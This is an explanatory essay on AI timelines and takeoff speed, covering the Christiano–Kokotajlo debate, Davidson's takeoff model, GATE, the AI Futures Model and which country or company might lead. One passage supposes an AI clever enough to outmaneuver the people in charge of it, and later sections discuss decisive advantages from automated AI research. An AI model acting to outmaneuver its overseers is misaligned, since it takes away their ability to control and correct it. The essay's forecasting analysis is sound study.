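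Even with flat spending, a developer in 2045 would have about 400 times as much compute as in 2030 if chip performance per dollar kept growing 1.49× a year. How much of that compute would be spare depends on why AGI was late. If it was late because it needs an enormous amount of compute, the first AGI would use most of what was available, and each copy would probably be expensive to run. If it was late because researchers lacked one crucial idea, the chips would already be there when someone found it, and takeoff could be very fast.

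So far AI has improved mainly through more compute and a steady stream of better algorithms, which makes it seem less likely that transformative AI depends on a missing idea. But if developers scale up today's methods for another twenty years and still don't have transformative AI, a missing idea becomes a much better explanation. Takeoff may therefore be fast if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, slower if it arrives in the 2030s, and perhaps fast again if it takes much longer.

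A late takeoff could also be short because the two milestones are close together. Suppose transformative AI takes 3×10³³ operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Both numbers are far above the 2×10²⁹ that Epoch AI expects to be feasible by 2030, so both milestones would come late. But superintelligence needs only about 3.3 times as much compute as transformative AI, so if compute is growing 3.3× a year at that point, the takeoff lasts one year. With flat spending, developers would reach transformative AI around 2055 and superintelligence about three years later.

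Whether a forecast counts as "late" also depends on when someone makes it. Predicting that superintelligence would arrive in 2029 after a one-year takeoff meant a late and fast takeoff in 2000, but the same prediction made in 2026 implies short timelines. The calendar date affects takeoff speed only through the conditions at the time, such as how quickly compute is growing and how much of it is unused.

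### Arriving early and hurrying

Altman and his opponents could both be right. In a hypothetical example, developers who hurry reach AGI a year sooner, but the takeoff lasts six months longer because they have already used up some of the overhang.

| | If developers don't hurry | If developers hurry |
|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to improve | AGI in 2030, takeoff of 1 year | AGI in 2029, takeoff of 1.5 years |
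| AI is hard to improve | AGI in 2040, takeoff of 6 years | AGI in 2039, takeoff of 6.5 years |

Hurrying AI development lengthens the takeoff in both rows of the table, as Altman argued. But someone who sees AGI arrive in 2029 or 2030 learns that AI is easy to improve, and should therefore expect a takeoff of about one year instead of six.

A company deciding how fast to go should therefore compare the two columns, and a forecaster should compare the two rows. The company may have less choice than it seems. One reader replied to Hadshar and Lintz that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz also acknowledge that their case could fail if some jumps in capability or compute are unavoidable.

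### One contradiction, two ways out

An argument from 2021 shows how people can agree that two forecasts are linked and still revise their forecasts in opposite directions. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo argued that this was hard to reconcile with AGI in less than ten years. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, then on Christiano's view the economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. Growth should probably have been picking up by 2021, but it wasn't.

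Christiano's view relies on investors noticing opportunities. If AI is going to be enormously valuable, people should invest heavily in weaker versions first, and those should change the economy before the strongest AI exists. Kokotajlo thought that fewer than seven orders of magnitude of extra compute might be enough to build something extremely powerful with the ideas of the time. If that was true, the industry was missing a huge opportunity, and there was less reason to trust investors to make the takeoff gradual.

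According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded from this that AGI within ten years was unlikely, while Kokotajlo mostly concluded that a slow takeoff was, though all three drew both conclusions to some extent.

We should expect this from people who start with different opinions. Suppose two forecasters at first treat the date and the speed as independent, then learn that an early date and a slow takeoff can't both happen. Each sets the probability of that combination to zero and scales up the other three until they add up to 100%.

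| | Chance of an early date | Chance of a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, before | 30% | 80% |
| Anna, after | 8% | 74% |
| Ben, before | 70% | 50% |
| Ben, after | 54% | 23% |

Anna gave early-and-slow a 24% chance, so ruling it out leaves her with 76%. Only 6 points of that are early, so she now gives an early date an 8% chance (6 out of 76), and she barely changes her mind about the speed. Ben's update is equally valid. He still thinks an early date is more likely than not, but his probability of a slow takeoff has fallen by more than half.

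A debate from the same year, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), touched on the same pattern. Christiano often stressed that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, since weaker AI does a lot before the strongest AI arrives. Yudkowsky found this misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to come more years after 2021. Christiano's point holds if everyone agrees on when the strongest AI arrives, but Yudkowsky was describing people's actual forecasts, and those who expected a slow takeoff, like Anna, tended to expect the strongest AI to arrive late.

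### What growth in 2026 shows

The world economy is still growing at about 3% a year. To double over the four years from 2025 to 2028, it would now have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. That isn't going to happen, so a slow takeoff almost certainly won't lead to human-level AI in 2030. Either human-level AI will come later, or the economy won't speed up first.

Christiano now thinks very powerful AI is much more likely to arrive soon. In 2023 he gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third, unless developers slow down. TheZvi quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake as a forecaster was that AI "moved way faster than I anticipated". He changed his mind because of what AI can now do in mathematics and computer science research, and because of reports that AI progress had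 roughly doubled its pace over the previous six to twelve months. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that systems far more capable than today's could exist within six to twelve months.

He has also revised his view of the speed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, while warning against putting much confidence in the data. His probabilities of an early AGI and a fast takeoff have therefore both risen, which fits what Kokotajlo said Christiano believed in 2021, that an early AGI would probably mean a fast takeoff.

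On the main point, Kokotajlo looks closer to right than Christiano and Cotra were in 2021. AI has advanced quickly while economic growth has hardly moved. But ordinary growth in 2026 is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than it seems, because a smooth takeoff might not be visible in the growth figures yet either.

AI revenue illustrates why. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies had revenue of around $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of about 4.1 each year. Suppose that this growth continues, that all of the revenue adds to world output (about $117 trillion in 2025), and that the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

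| Year | AI revenue at the end of the year | Growth of the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.3 trillion | 3% |
| 2028 | $1.4 trillion | 4% |
| 2029 | $5.7 trillion | 6% |
| 2030 | $23 trillion | 16% |
| 2031 | $95 trillion | 48% |
| 2032 | $390 trillion | 127% |

In this example, nobody would notice anything unusual before about 2029, and three years later the economy would be doubling in a year. The economy almost doubles over the four years from 2028 to 2031 and then more than doubles in 2032, so the example narrowly misses Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Revenue grows by the same factor every year, and the economy seems to change abruptly only because AI starts out as a small part of it.

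The example is not a forecast, and the AI Futures Project calls this kind of extrapolation a bit silly because every fast-growing technology sector so far has eventually leveled off. Revenue also overstates what AI adds to output when customers switch from other products. Christiano's November interview covered why revenue growth is slowing even though AI progress has sped up. If that continues, AI research will accelerate well before the economy does, the opposite of the order Christiano predicted in 2018.

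### Economic growth and AI capability can come apart

Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow takeoff is based only on economic growth. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 but companies took years to adopt it, the economy could double between 2028 and 2031 and then again in 2032. That would count as a slow takeoff, even though AI had gone from today's level to superintelligence in about a year.

Kokotajlo objected to using growth as the measure for a similar reason. He wants to forecast the point at which people can no longer prevent a disaster, and he thinks it will probably come before growth speeds up. An AI that cost $10,000 per hour of thinking would be too expensive to replace most workers, but it might still be clever enough to outmaneuver the people in charge of it. Similarly, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but growth in world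 output didn't speed up much until around 1850.

The two measures can also differ in the other direction. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to forecast AI at Epoch AI, told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that they expect AGI in 2045 or later and don't find an intelligence explosion plausible. They still expect explosive economic growth. Besiroglu compares the idea of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as engines. Their forecast is a late and slow takeoff if measured by AI capability, but it could be a fast one if measured by growth.

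### Short timelines without a takeoff

Many people expect AGI soon but don't expect it to change much, which may seem strange if an early AGI usually means a fast takeoff. In her February 2026 post, Cotra suspects that many of the people who aren't worried about AI causing human extinction used to think AGI was far away, and now think it is close but expect it to transform the world very slowly, if at all.

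The people Cotra describes expect modest economic effects after AGI, so they would predict ordinary growth in 2026. Their slow takeoff differs from the one in the 2021 argument, where Christiano expected large economic effects before the most powerful AI. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore counts against an early version of his view.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Mounk in July 2026 that AI might be as important as electricity but that its effects would take decades (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*). He sees many bottlenecks between more capable AI and a changed economy, because so much has to go right before a business can rely on AI.

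To make these views comparable, Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, the question is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields will then make in each calendar year.

- On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology changes little. The resulting superintelligence then produces, in months or even days, technologies that would have taken people centuries.
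- On the slow view, AI also improves itself faster and faster, but it needs robots, factories and chip production to do so. The world becomes unrecognizable within years, and physical technology starts to speed up before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking.
- On the view that there will be no takeoff, research goes modestly faster, or AI merely prevents it from slowing down. The richest economies keep growing at about 2% a year, or perhaps half a percentage point more.

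The evidence from 2026 fits the slow view least well. METR, which measures AI time horizons, found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that AI appeared to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". World growth shows no matching acceleration in the physical economy.

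On the fast view, the early months of a takeoff would bring faster software and an ordinary economy. The same pattern fits the view that there will be no takeoff, if faster AI research has little effect outside AI companies, so growth figures can't yet distinguish the two views. Cotra's yardstick could, because on the fast view a burst of new physical technology should follow soon after AI becomes superintelligent, while Narayanan's view is that even very capable AI would take decades to have that kind of effect.

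## What do models that forecast the date and the takeoff together find?

A joint model calculates the date and the takeoff from the same inputs, so it shows how changing one input affects both. In the two most detailed models, one by Tom Davidson and one by the AI Futures Project, early dates tend to come with fast takeoffs. The modelers built part of that link into both models, and their forecasts of takeoff length rest on weaker evidence than their forecasts of the date.

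### A gap divided by a speed

Davidson's 2023 model, which he built for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, starts from simple division:

takeoff time = gap ÷ average speed

The gap is the difference, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, between training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and training AI that can do all of them. Davidson's full write-up, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI "can do" a task if organizations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority.

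Davidson's best guess for the gap was 4 orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from 1 to 8 was possible. His evidence was thin and pointed in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5.
- A person with a 10% bigger brain has about 5 more IQ points on average. If that held for a brain ten times the size (he called this extrapolating "heroically"), the gain would be about 120 points, probably enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times the training compute, so this suggests a gap of 2.
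- Some tasks may need training in which feedback takes months instead of seconds. If AI can learn the easiest 20% of tasks without such training but not the rest, the gap is more than 5.

The speed is the combined growth in algorithmic efficiency, chip performance per dollar and spending on the largest training run. Davidson expected 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, while developers could still increase the share of the world's chips used in one run, and 0.4 after that. At an average of 0.5, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes 8 years to cross. He then added complications one at a time.

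| Version of the model | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| Gap of 4, average speed of 0.5, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Investment modeled in more detail, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also does part of the research | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

Automation makes the largest difference. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get through twice as much. More generally, if AI does a fraction f of the tasks, research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − f). The speedup can be larger because AI workers may far outnumber the people who did those tasks. Davidson's best guess for the upper limit was 1/(1 − f)³. With these limits, automating 20% of tasks makes research 1.25 to 2 times as fast and automating 75% makes it 4 to 64 times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes near the end of the takeoff.

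The simulations gave a shorter takeoff than Davidson's best-guess inputs, partly because a low compute requirement rules out a large gap, which lowered the median gap to 3.3. They also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The shortest 10% of takeoffs took less than ten months, and the longest 10% took more than twelve years.

### What moves both the date and the takeoff

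The compute requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed. With a median requirement of 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms, Davidson's median date was 2043 and his median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. When he lowered the requirement to about 10³¹, the date moved to 2033 and the takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

A low requirement shortens the takeoff for two reasons. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AI that can do everything. And if that AI comes early, developers are probably still using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they can raise that share quickly.

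The size of the gap has a different effect. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then grows 2.5 times as fast. Automation sped up Davidson's takeoffs by roughly that much.

| Orders of magnitude to full automation | Gap | AI can do 20% of tasks after | Takeoff | AI can do all tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12 years | 3.2 years | 15.2 years |
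| 10 | 6 | 8 years | 4.8 years | 12.8 years |
| 5 | 3 | 4 years | 2.4 years | 6.4 years |

If full automation requires 10 more orders of magnitude of compute, widening the gap between useful AI and full automation from 4 orders of magnitude to 6 slows the takeoff but brings full automation forward by more than two years, because useful AI arrives sooner and spends longer helping with research. Reducing the total from 10 to 5 makes full automation come earlier and the takeoff faster. So people with early dates should expect fast takeoffs if the disagreement is mostly about how much compute is required, but slow ones if people agree on that and disagree about the gap.

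Davidson found the first pattern overall, but he had set the simulations to pair high requirements with wide gaps and low requirements with fast-growing investment. He later thought he had probably made these correlations too strong.

His model also shows why a takeoff lasting decades is hard to defend. People who expect one usually believe that AI well short of full automation will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that full automation doesn't need an extreme amount of compute. But AI that valuable would attract huge investment and speed up research, so developers would meet a moderate compute requirement within about ten years. People who expect a very slow takeoff therefore have to give up one of these beliefs. Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to take decades, could give up the first, since he doubts that businesses can put capable AI to use quickly.

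Modeling the takeoff also changes the forecast date. Davidson's median was ten years earlier than the one the biological anchors method gave for the same requirement, mainly because AI starts helping with research before it can do all of the work.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, newer data on compute and algorithms moves the model's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The same data should also shorten the takeoff. At the recent growth rate of about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes 3.6 years to cross without help from AI, and about a year and a half if automation again makes progress 2.5 times as fast.

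### GATE: letting investment respond

Davidson assumed how fast investment would grow. In his model, the world "wakes up" when AI can do about 6% of tasks, and spending then grows faster. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment from the returns it would bring. Spending on AI buys effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output goes back into AI. GATE uses Davidson's gap to set how suddenly automation happens. With a smaller gap, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates more tasks.

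GATE's 2034 date for full automation depends on the investment decisions of an imaginary planner who can foresee the results and wants to maximize long-run consumption. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, this planner immediately invests 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. The default settings also produce economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls extremely unlikely. Optional settings make the results less extreme, for example by making investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate.

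GATE's date is therefore weak evidence, and Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The model is more useful for showing how investors' expectations affect when automation arrives, which Davidson's model leaves out. The more strongly investors expect automation to pay off soon, the more they spend now and the sooner it arrives.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

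The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, simulates research inside a leading AI company and leaves out the wider economy. It divides that research into two skills. Coding covers everything involved in building and running experiments. Research judgment, which the modelers call "research taste", means choosing a direction, picking the most informative experiments and learning from the results.

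In the coding stage, AI takes over a growing share of programming until AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. The company can then run experiments faster, but with diminishing returns. A hundred times as much coding labor in parallel helps only about as much as making the original programmers ten times faster, and every experiment still needs chips.

The judgment stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the 2025 version, one of the very best human researchers got 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI replaces researchers whose judgment is worse than its own, which makes little difference when only the weakest can be replaced but much more once AI is better than most of them.

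After that, AI does all of the research, and the simulations differed in how fast it could improve itself. Some reached superintelligence within months. In others, the improvement stalled, and reaching superintelligence required more chips.

### When does the software feedback loop speed up?

Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. This loop doesn't necessarily accelerate, because improvements also get harder to find. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the outcome depends on two numbers:

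- M is how many orders of magnitude of research output the company gains, through better judgment, when its software becomes ten times as efficient.
- β is how many orders of magnitude the total stock of research has to grow to make the software ten times as efficient.

The loop accelerates if M is greater than β. In December 2025, Lifland's median values were about 0.25 for M and 0.32 for β. With those values, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes AI's research about 1.8 times as productive, but the next tenfold gain takes about 2.1 times as much research. Each gain therefore takes longer than the one before.

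The modelers summarize this with a ratio, b. They measure how much AI speeds up research, and divide the time that one doubling of this speed-up takes by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. To isolate the effect of judgment, they assume that the company gets no extra chips or coding labor, and they ignore the limits of intelligence. The ratio is then:

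b = 2^(β/M − 1)

Lifland's median values give a ratio of 1.2, while the older model behind *AI 2027* implied about 0.7. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and there are ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times as fast.

| Ratio | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 weeks | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 15 months | 6.5 years |

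At a ratio of 0.7, even an infinite number of doublings would take only ten months, so some limit must stop the process. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI automates AI research, it could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching such limits. At recent rates, that much progress would take 6 to 16 years.

A ratio above 1 makes a very fast takeoff unlikely, but it doesn't imply a takeoff of 6.5 years, because a real company would keep adding chips and better coding would help a little. With Lifland's inputs, the median simulation took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The ratio was below 1 in 38% of simulations.

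The *AI 2027* figure came from a cruder method. For each step, the modelers guessed how long people would need without AI and divided by how much AI would speed them up. Lifland recalls that they guessed about three years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher and a fivefold speedup from AI, which gave about seven months. The newer model gives a slower result mainly because the modelers looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills and concluded that its research judgment would improve more slowly than they had assumed.

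### Why early arrivals were usually faster

In the December 2025 simulations, the chance of a ratio below 0.7 rose from 17% to 35% in runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, though most of those runs still had a higher ratio.

Some inputs affect both the date and the takeoff, including β, which measures how hard improvements are to find. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the inputs with the largest effect on the date were β and how much more efficient AI has to become to automate more of the work.

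The modelers reasonably assumed that progress at coding and progress at research judgment are linked. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, sees early research judgment as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. But the assumed link produces part of the jump from 17% to 35%, so the jump is not independent evidence that early arrivals lead to fast takeoffs.

The date itself also affects the length of the takeoff, because the model assumes that compute will grow more slowly later on. In a test from the online discussion of the model, making long tasks harder for AI to master delayed the Automated Coder until January 2040. Superintelligence followed four years and two months later, compared with 2.7 years under the original settings. Slowing the current growth of time horizons instead delayed the Automated Coder until December 2039, and the takeoff again lasted four years and two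 months. The matching results suggest that slower compute growth lengthened the takeoff, although both changes also made coding automation more gradual.

### Where the models are weak

Nobody knows how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow automated research. Lifland thinks that in the model, unlimited coding labor with today's chips and research judgment would make AI research about 15 times as fast. More coding labor couldn't speed it up further, because even experiments written instantly would have to wait for chips. The modelers' 90% range for this limit is 2 to about 200 times as fast.

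In the model, AI gets around the shortage through better judgment, which is defined so that five times better judgment gets five times as much out of each chip. This works if there are much better experiments to choose, but there may not be. Among people, each step up in ability multiplies the value of the experiments a researcher chooses. If that pattern continued, an AI three times as far above the median researcher as the best humans are would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. One commenter pointed out that nobody knows whether experiments that good exist.

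Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, that software can't improve faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. The truth could lie in between, since a company with abundant AI labor might switch to research that needs fewer chips.

Many other inputs are guesses. Lifland said the most important input for a fast takeoff is how quickly AI's research judgment improves, and that hardly anyone had studied this publicly. To estimate it, the team asked people how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, then looked at how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability in other fields.

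The date is also sensitive to the model's inputs. According to METR, changing just one of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a version with only 8 inputs and no time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research was 2032, even though it assumed that AI never automates the last fraction of the work.

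The similar result somewhat supports the date forecast, but Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model, based it on the original and took many of its inputs from other forecasts. Kwa's model also leaves out improvements in research judgment beyond the human level, so it can't be used to check the takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speeds than on dates.

The AI Futures Model also leaves out AI that designs better chips, builds chip factories or makes the whole economy grow faster. This omission hardly affects a takeoff of a few months, which would be over before anyone could build a factory. It matters more for slow takeoffs, which could speed up as automated industry produced more chips. Lifland adjusted for this and other omissions by hand, raising the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%,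 but the chance of doing it in under one year only from 26% to 30%.

No single model covers the whole period well. Davidson's model and GATE include hardware and the economy, but neither Davidson nor the GATE paper claims that their model works well after AI has automated all of AI research.

### The August 2026 version

*AI 2027* and the 2025 model both allowed very fast takeoffs, partly because software improvements took effect almost at once. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* argued that a company could almost immediately use better algorithms to train better AI. But training takes time, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly. This made the modeled takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely.

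This mostly affects fast takeoffs. In the example of ten doublings, if training meant that each doubling took at least a month, the ten-month takeoff would last about 14 months. The 6.5-year takeoff wouldn't change, because its shortest doubling already takes three months.

The new version also adds two ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder has to be. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the modelers prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

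Both methods gave dates close to the one from time horizons. The project found this somewhat encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the programmer method before choosing his inputs for it. The agreement also provides little evidence about how long the takeoff lasts, because the three methods only set when it starts.

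Early results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests AI's research judgment, had the opposite effect from the training delay. They led Lifland to raise by about 10% his estimate of how quickly that judgment improves.

The model still leaves out automated chip design and production. Brendan Halstead, another modeler, corrected for this by giving each simulation a random maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case real research has delays that the model omits. These limits are rough guesses, and they make both very long and very short takeoffs less likely.

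## How do the date, the takeoff and the cost of compute limit who builds it?

American companies have the best AI models and most of the chips, so if transformative AI arrives in the next year or two, one of them will very probably build it. A later date gives others time to catch up. The cost of compute determines who can afford to compete, and takeoff speed determines how much of an advantage a small lead gives.

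### Who leads in 2027, 2035 and 2045?

Forethought considers who would lead if AI fully automates AI research by the end of each of these years:

- 2027: One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first.
- 2035: The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it learns to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Within the United States, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders.
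- 2045: The two countries are about equally likely to lead.

One Forethought researcher guessed the chance that the United States beats China, and another guessed each country's chance of gaining a decisive advantage, enough to dominate all the others.

| AI research automated by the end of | US beats China | US gains a decisive advantage | China gains a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95% | 85% | 10% |
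| 2035 | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| 2045 | 50% | 35% | 50% |

These numbers are very rough, and part of the pattern would appear even if China had no special strengths. Suppose the United States is ahead at the end of 2026, and each year there is a 5% chance that the lead passes from one country to the other. The United States then has a 95% chance of being ahead at the end of 2027, 69% at the end of 2035 and 57% at the end of 2045. That chance never falls below 50%, so anyone who expects China to be ahead in 2045 needs a reason to think that China will do better from now on.

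Forethought argues that the United States currently controls the supply chain for advanced chips, but will lose that advantage if China can make them itself. It also argues that a late takeoff is more likely to depend on producing huge numbers of chips, and that China may be better at expanding industry quickly.

Companies probably lose their lead more often than countries do. If the leading company had a 20% chance each year of permanently losing its lead, its chance of still leading would be 13% in 2035 and about 1% in 2045. Forethought also thinks that government control of AI development becomes more likely over time.

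In 2026, Chinese models are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own chips. The comparison leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the real gap may be larger.

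The limited evidence on chips looks much worse for China. Huawei's data center in Horinger is far smaller than the largest American one, so it is unclear how Chinese developers stay so close to American ones.

They may be getting much of their progress from methods that American companies discovered. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's methods spreading. This source of progress shrinks as the gap closes, so if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

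Gan's numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the model shows why following closely is easier than overtaking. Being close behind in AI models is therefore little reason to expect China to lead in 2027. Its chances of leading in 2035 depend more on whether it can make enough chips.

### Who can afford it?

Suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations. The compute requirement then gives a rough idea of who could pay for the training run.

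| Operations needed | Cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | $1 trillion | A few of the richest companies and states |
| 10²⁷ | $1 billion | Many large companies and most governments |
| 10²⁴ | $1 million | Thousands of companies and universities |

The supply of chips also limits who can build transformative AI. If training it takes a fifth of the world's AI compute, at most five projects can train it at the same time, however much money they have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had no more than a fifth at the end of 2025, so neither could have trained it alone.

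The leading AI companies could soon be spending more than almost anyone else can afford. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI companies might be spending more on data centers by 2028 than the US military budget, even if current trends slow somewhat.

But a high price keeps newcomers out only for a while. At the recent pace of improvement in chips and algorithms, the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. An AI that costs $1 trillion to train today would cost $1 billion in less than five years, if newcomers can learn the better algorithms.

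How much falling prices help companies that can't afford to build the first transformative AI depends on takeoff speed. In a ten-year takeoff, these companies could build one long before the takeoff ended, though the leaders would have moved on to more advanced systems by then. In a one-year takeoff, the price would only fall to about $220 billion, and the companies that started the takeoff would probably also finish it.

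### What if a new method needs very little compute?

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, described a future in which almost anyone could afford to build superintelligence. He thinks that large language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will eventually find a very different method, closer to how people learn. He argues that the brain is proof that such a method exists, and that the method must be fairly simple because the human genome is too small to contain a complicated one.

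Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI this way would take about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-4 took in 2022. That would be 2×10²² operations, which would cost $20,000 at the price assumed above. Such a low requirement changes the answers to all the other questions:

- The builder could be a small team. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train such an AI.
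- Takeoff would be very short. Byrnes expects it to take somewhere between no time at all and two years to get from a method that seems irrelevant to superintelligence. He thinks the remaining research might take 30 person-years at most, and there would already be plenty of chips. The largest training run that Epoch AI expects to be feasible by 2030 is ten million times as large as the one this method needs.
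- The date would depend on when someone has the right idea, so a slowdown in the growth of compute would hardly delay it.

The team that discovers the method might not stay ahead. If the method leaked, a large AI company could immediately train far bigger versions of the same AI. The team would have to keep the method secret until it had built something powerful enough to protect its lead.

Critics reply that if transformative AI needs a new method, it should also arrive later. Most people who expect it soon do so because language models have improved so quickly. Someone who thinks language models will stall no longer has that reason, and neuroscientists have already spent decades trying to work out how the brain learns.

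This is a good objection to anyone who expects a new method to produce superintelligence by 2028, but Byrnes's guess was 5 to 25 years, or roughly 2030 to 2050. He points out that only five years passed between the first large language models in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $1 million at the same assumed price. Many more people can now afford experiments on that scale to look for a better method.

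Byrnes compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The proof might turn out to be simple, but nobody had found it when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He doubts that language models will discover the missing method, but AI's progress since then in mathematics and computer science research makes it seem more likely that they could. If they can, the large companies that can run the most copies of them will have a better chance of finding it than a small team. Superintelligence could then be cheap to train and still come from one of today's leading companies.

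### How much is a three-month lead worth?

Suppose two companies go through the takeoff at the same steady pace, with one three months behind the other. If the takeoff lasts less than three months, the leader finishes before the rival starts. The lead hardly matters if the takeoff lasts much longer than that.

| Length of takeoff | How far the rival has got when the leader finishes |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 98% of the way |
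| 18 months | 83% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 6 weeks | Has not started |

Progress probably won't be steady, because AI will speed up the research, and that makes a lead more valuable. In Gan's model, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast as it was at the start, with the same compute. The second half of the improvement takes about three months. A rival three months behind would therefore be about halfway when the leader finished, instead of 83% of the way, as it would be if progress were steady.

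When AI progress is ten times as fast as usual, a company three months ahead of its rival has a lead equal to thirty months of progress at the usual pace. This would be like one company having the AI of December 2026 while its rival still had the AI of June 2024.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument that even a small lead would become insurmountable once AI automates AI research, because the gap would keep growing at an accelerating pace. The gap in capability would grow this way if progress keeps accelerating and the rival can't copy the leader's methods. But the rival may still be only three months behind in time, and unless someone stops it, it will have the same AI three months later. To stay ahead for good, the leader has to use its advantage before then or never hit a limit that would let the rival catch up.

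Secrecy could also lengthen the lead in time. If 81% of a follower's progress comes from the leader's methods, as in Gan's example, a leader that kept all its new methods secret would initially slow the follower to about a fifth of its previous pace. Secrecy might be easier for a leader that uses AI to do its research, because fewer people would need to know the methods, but a rival could still steal them.

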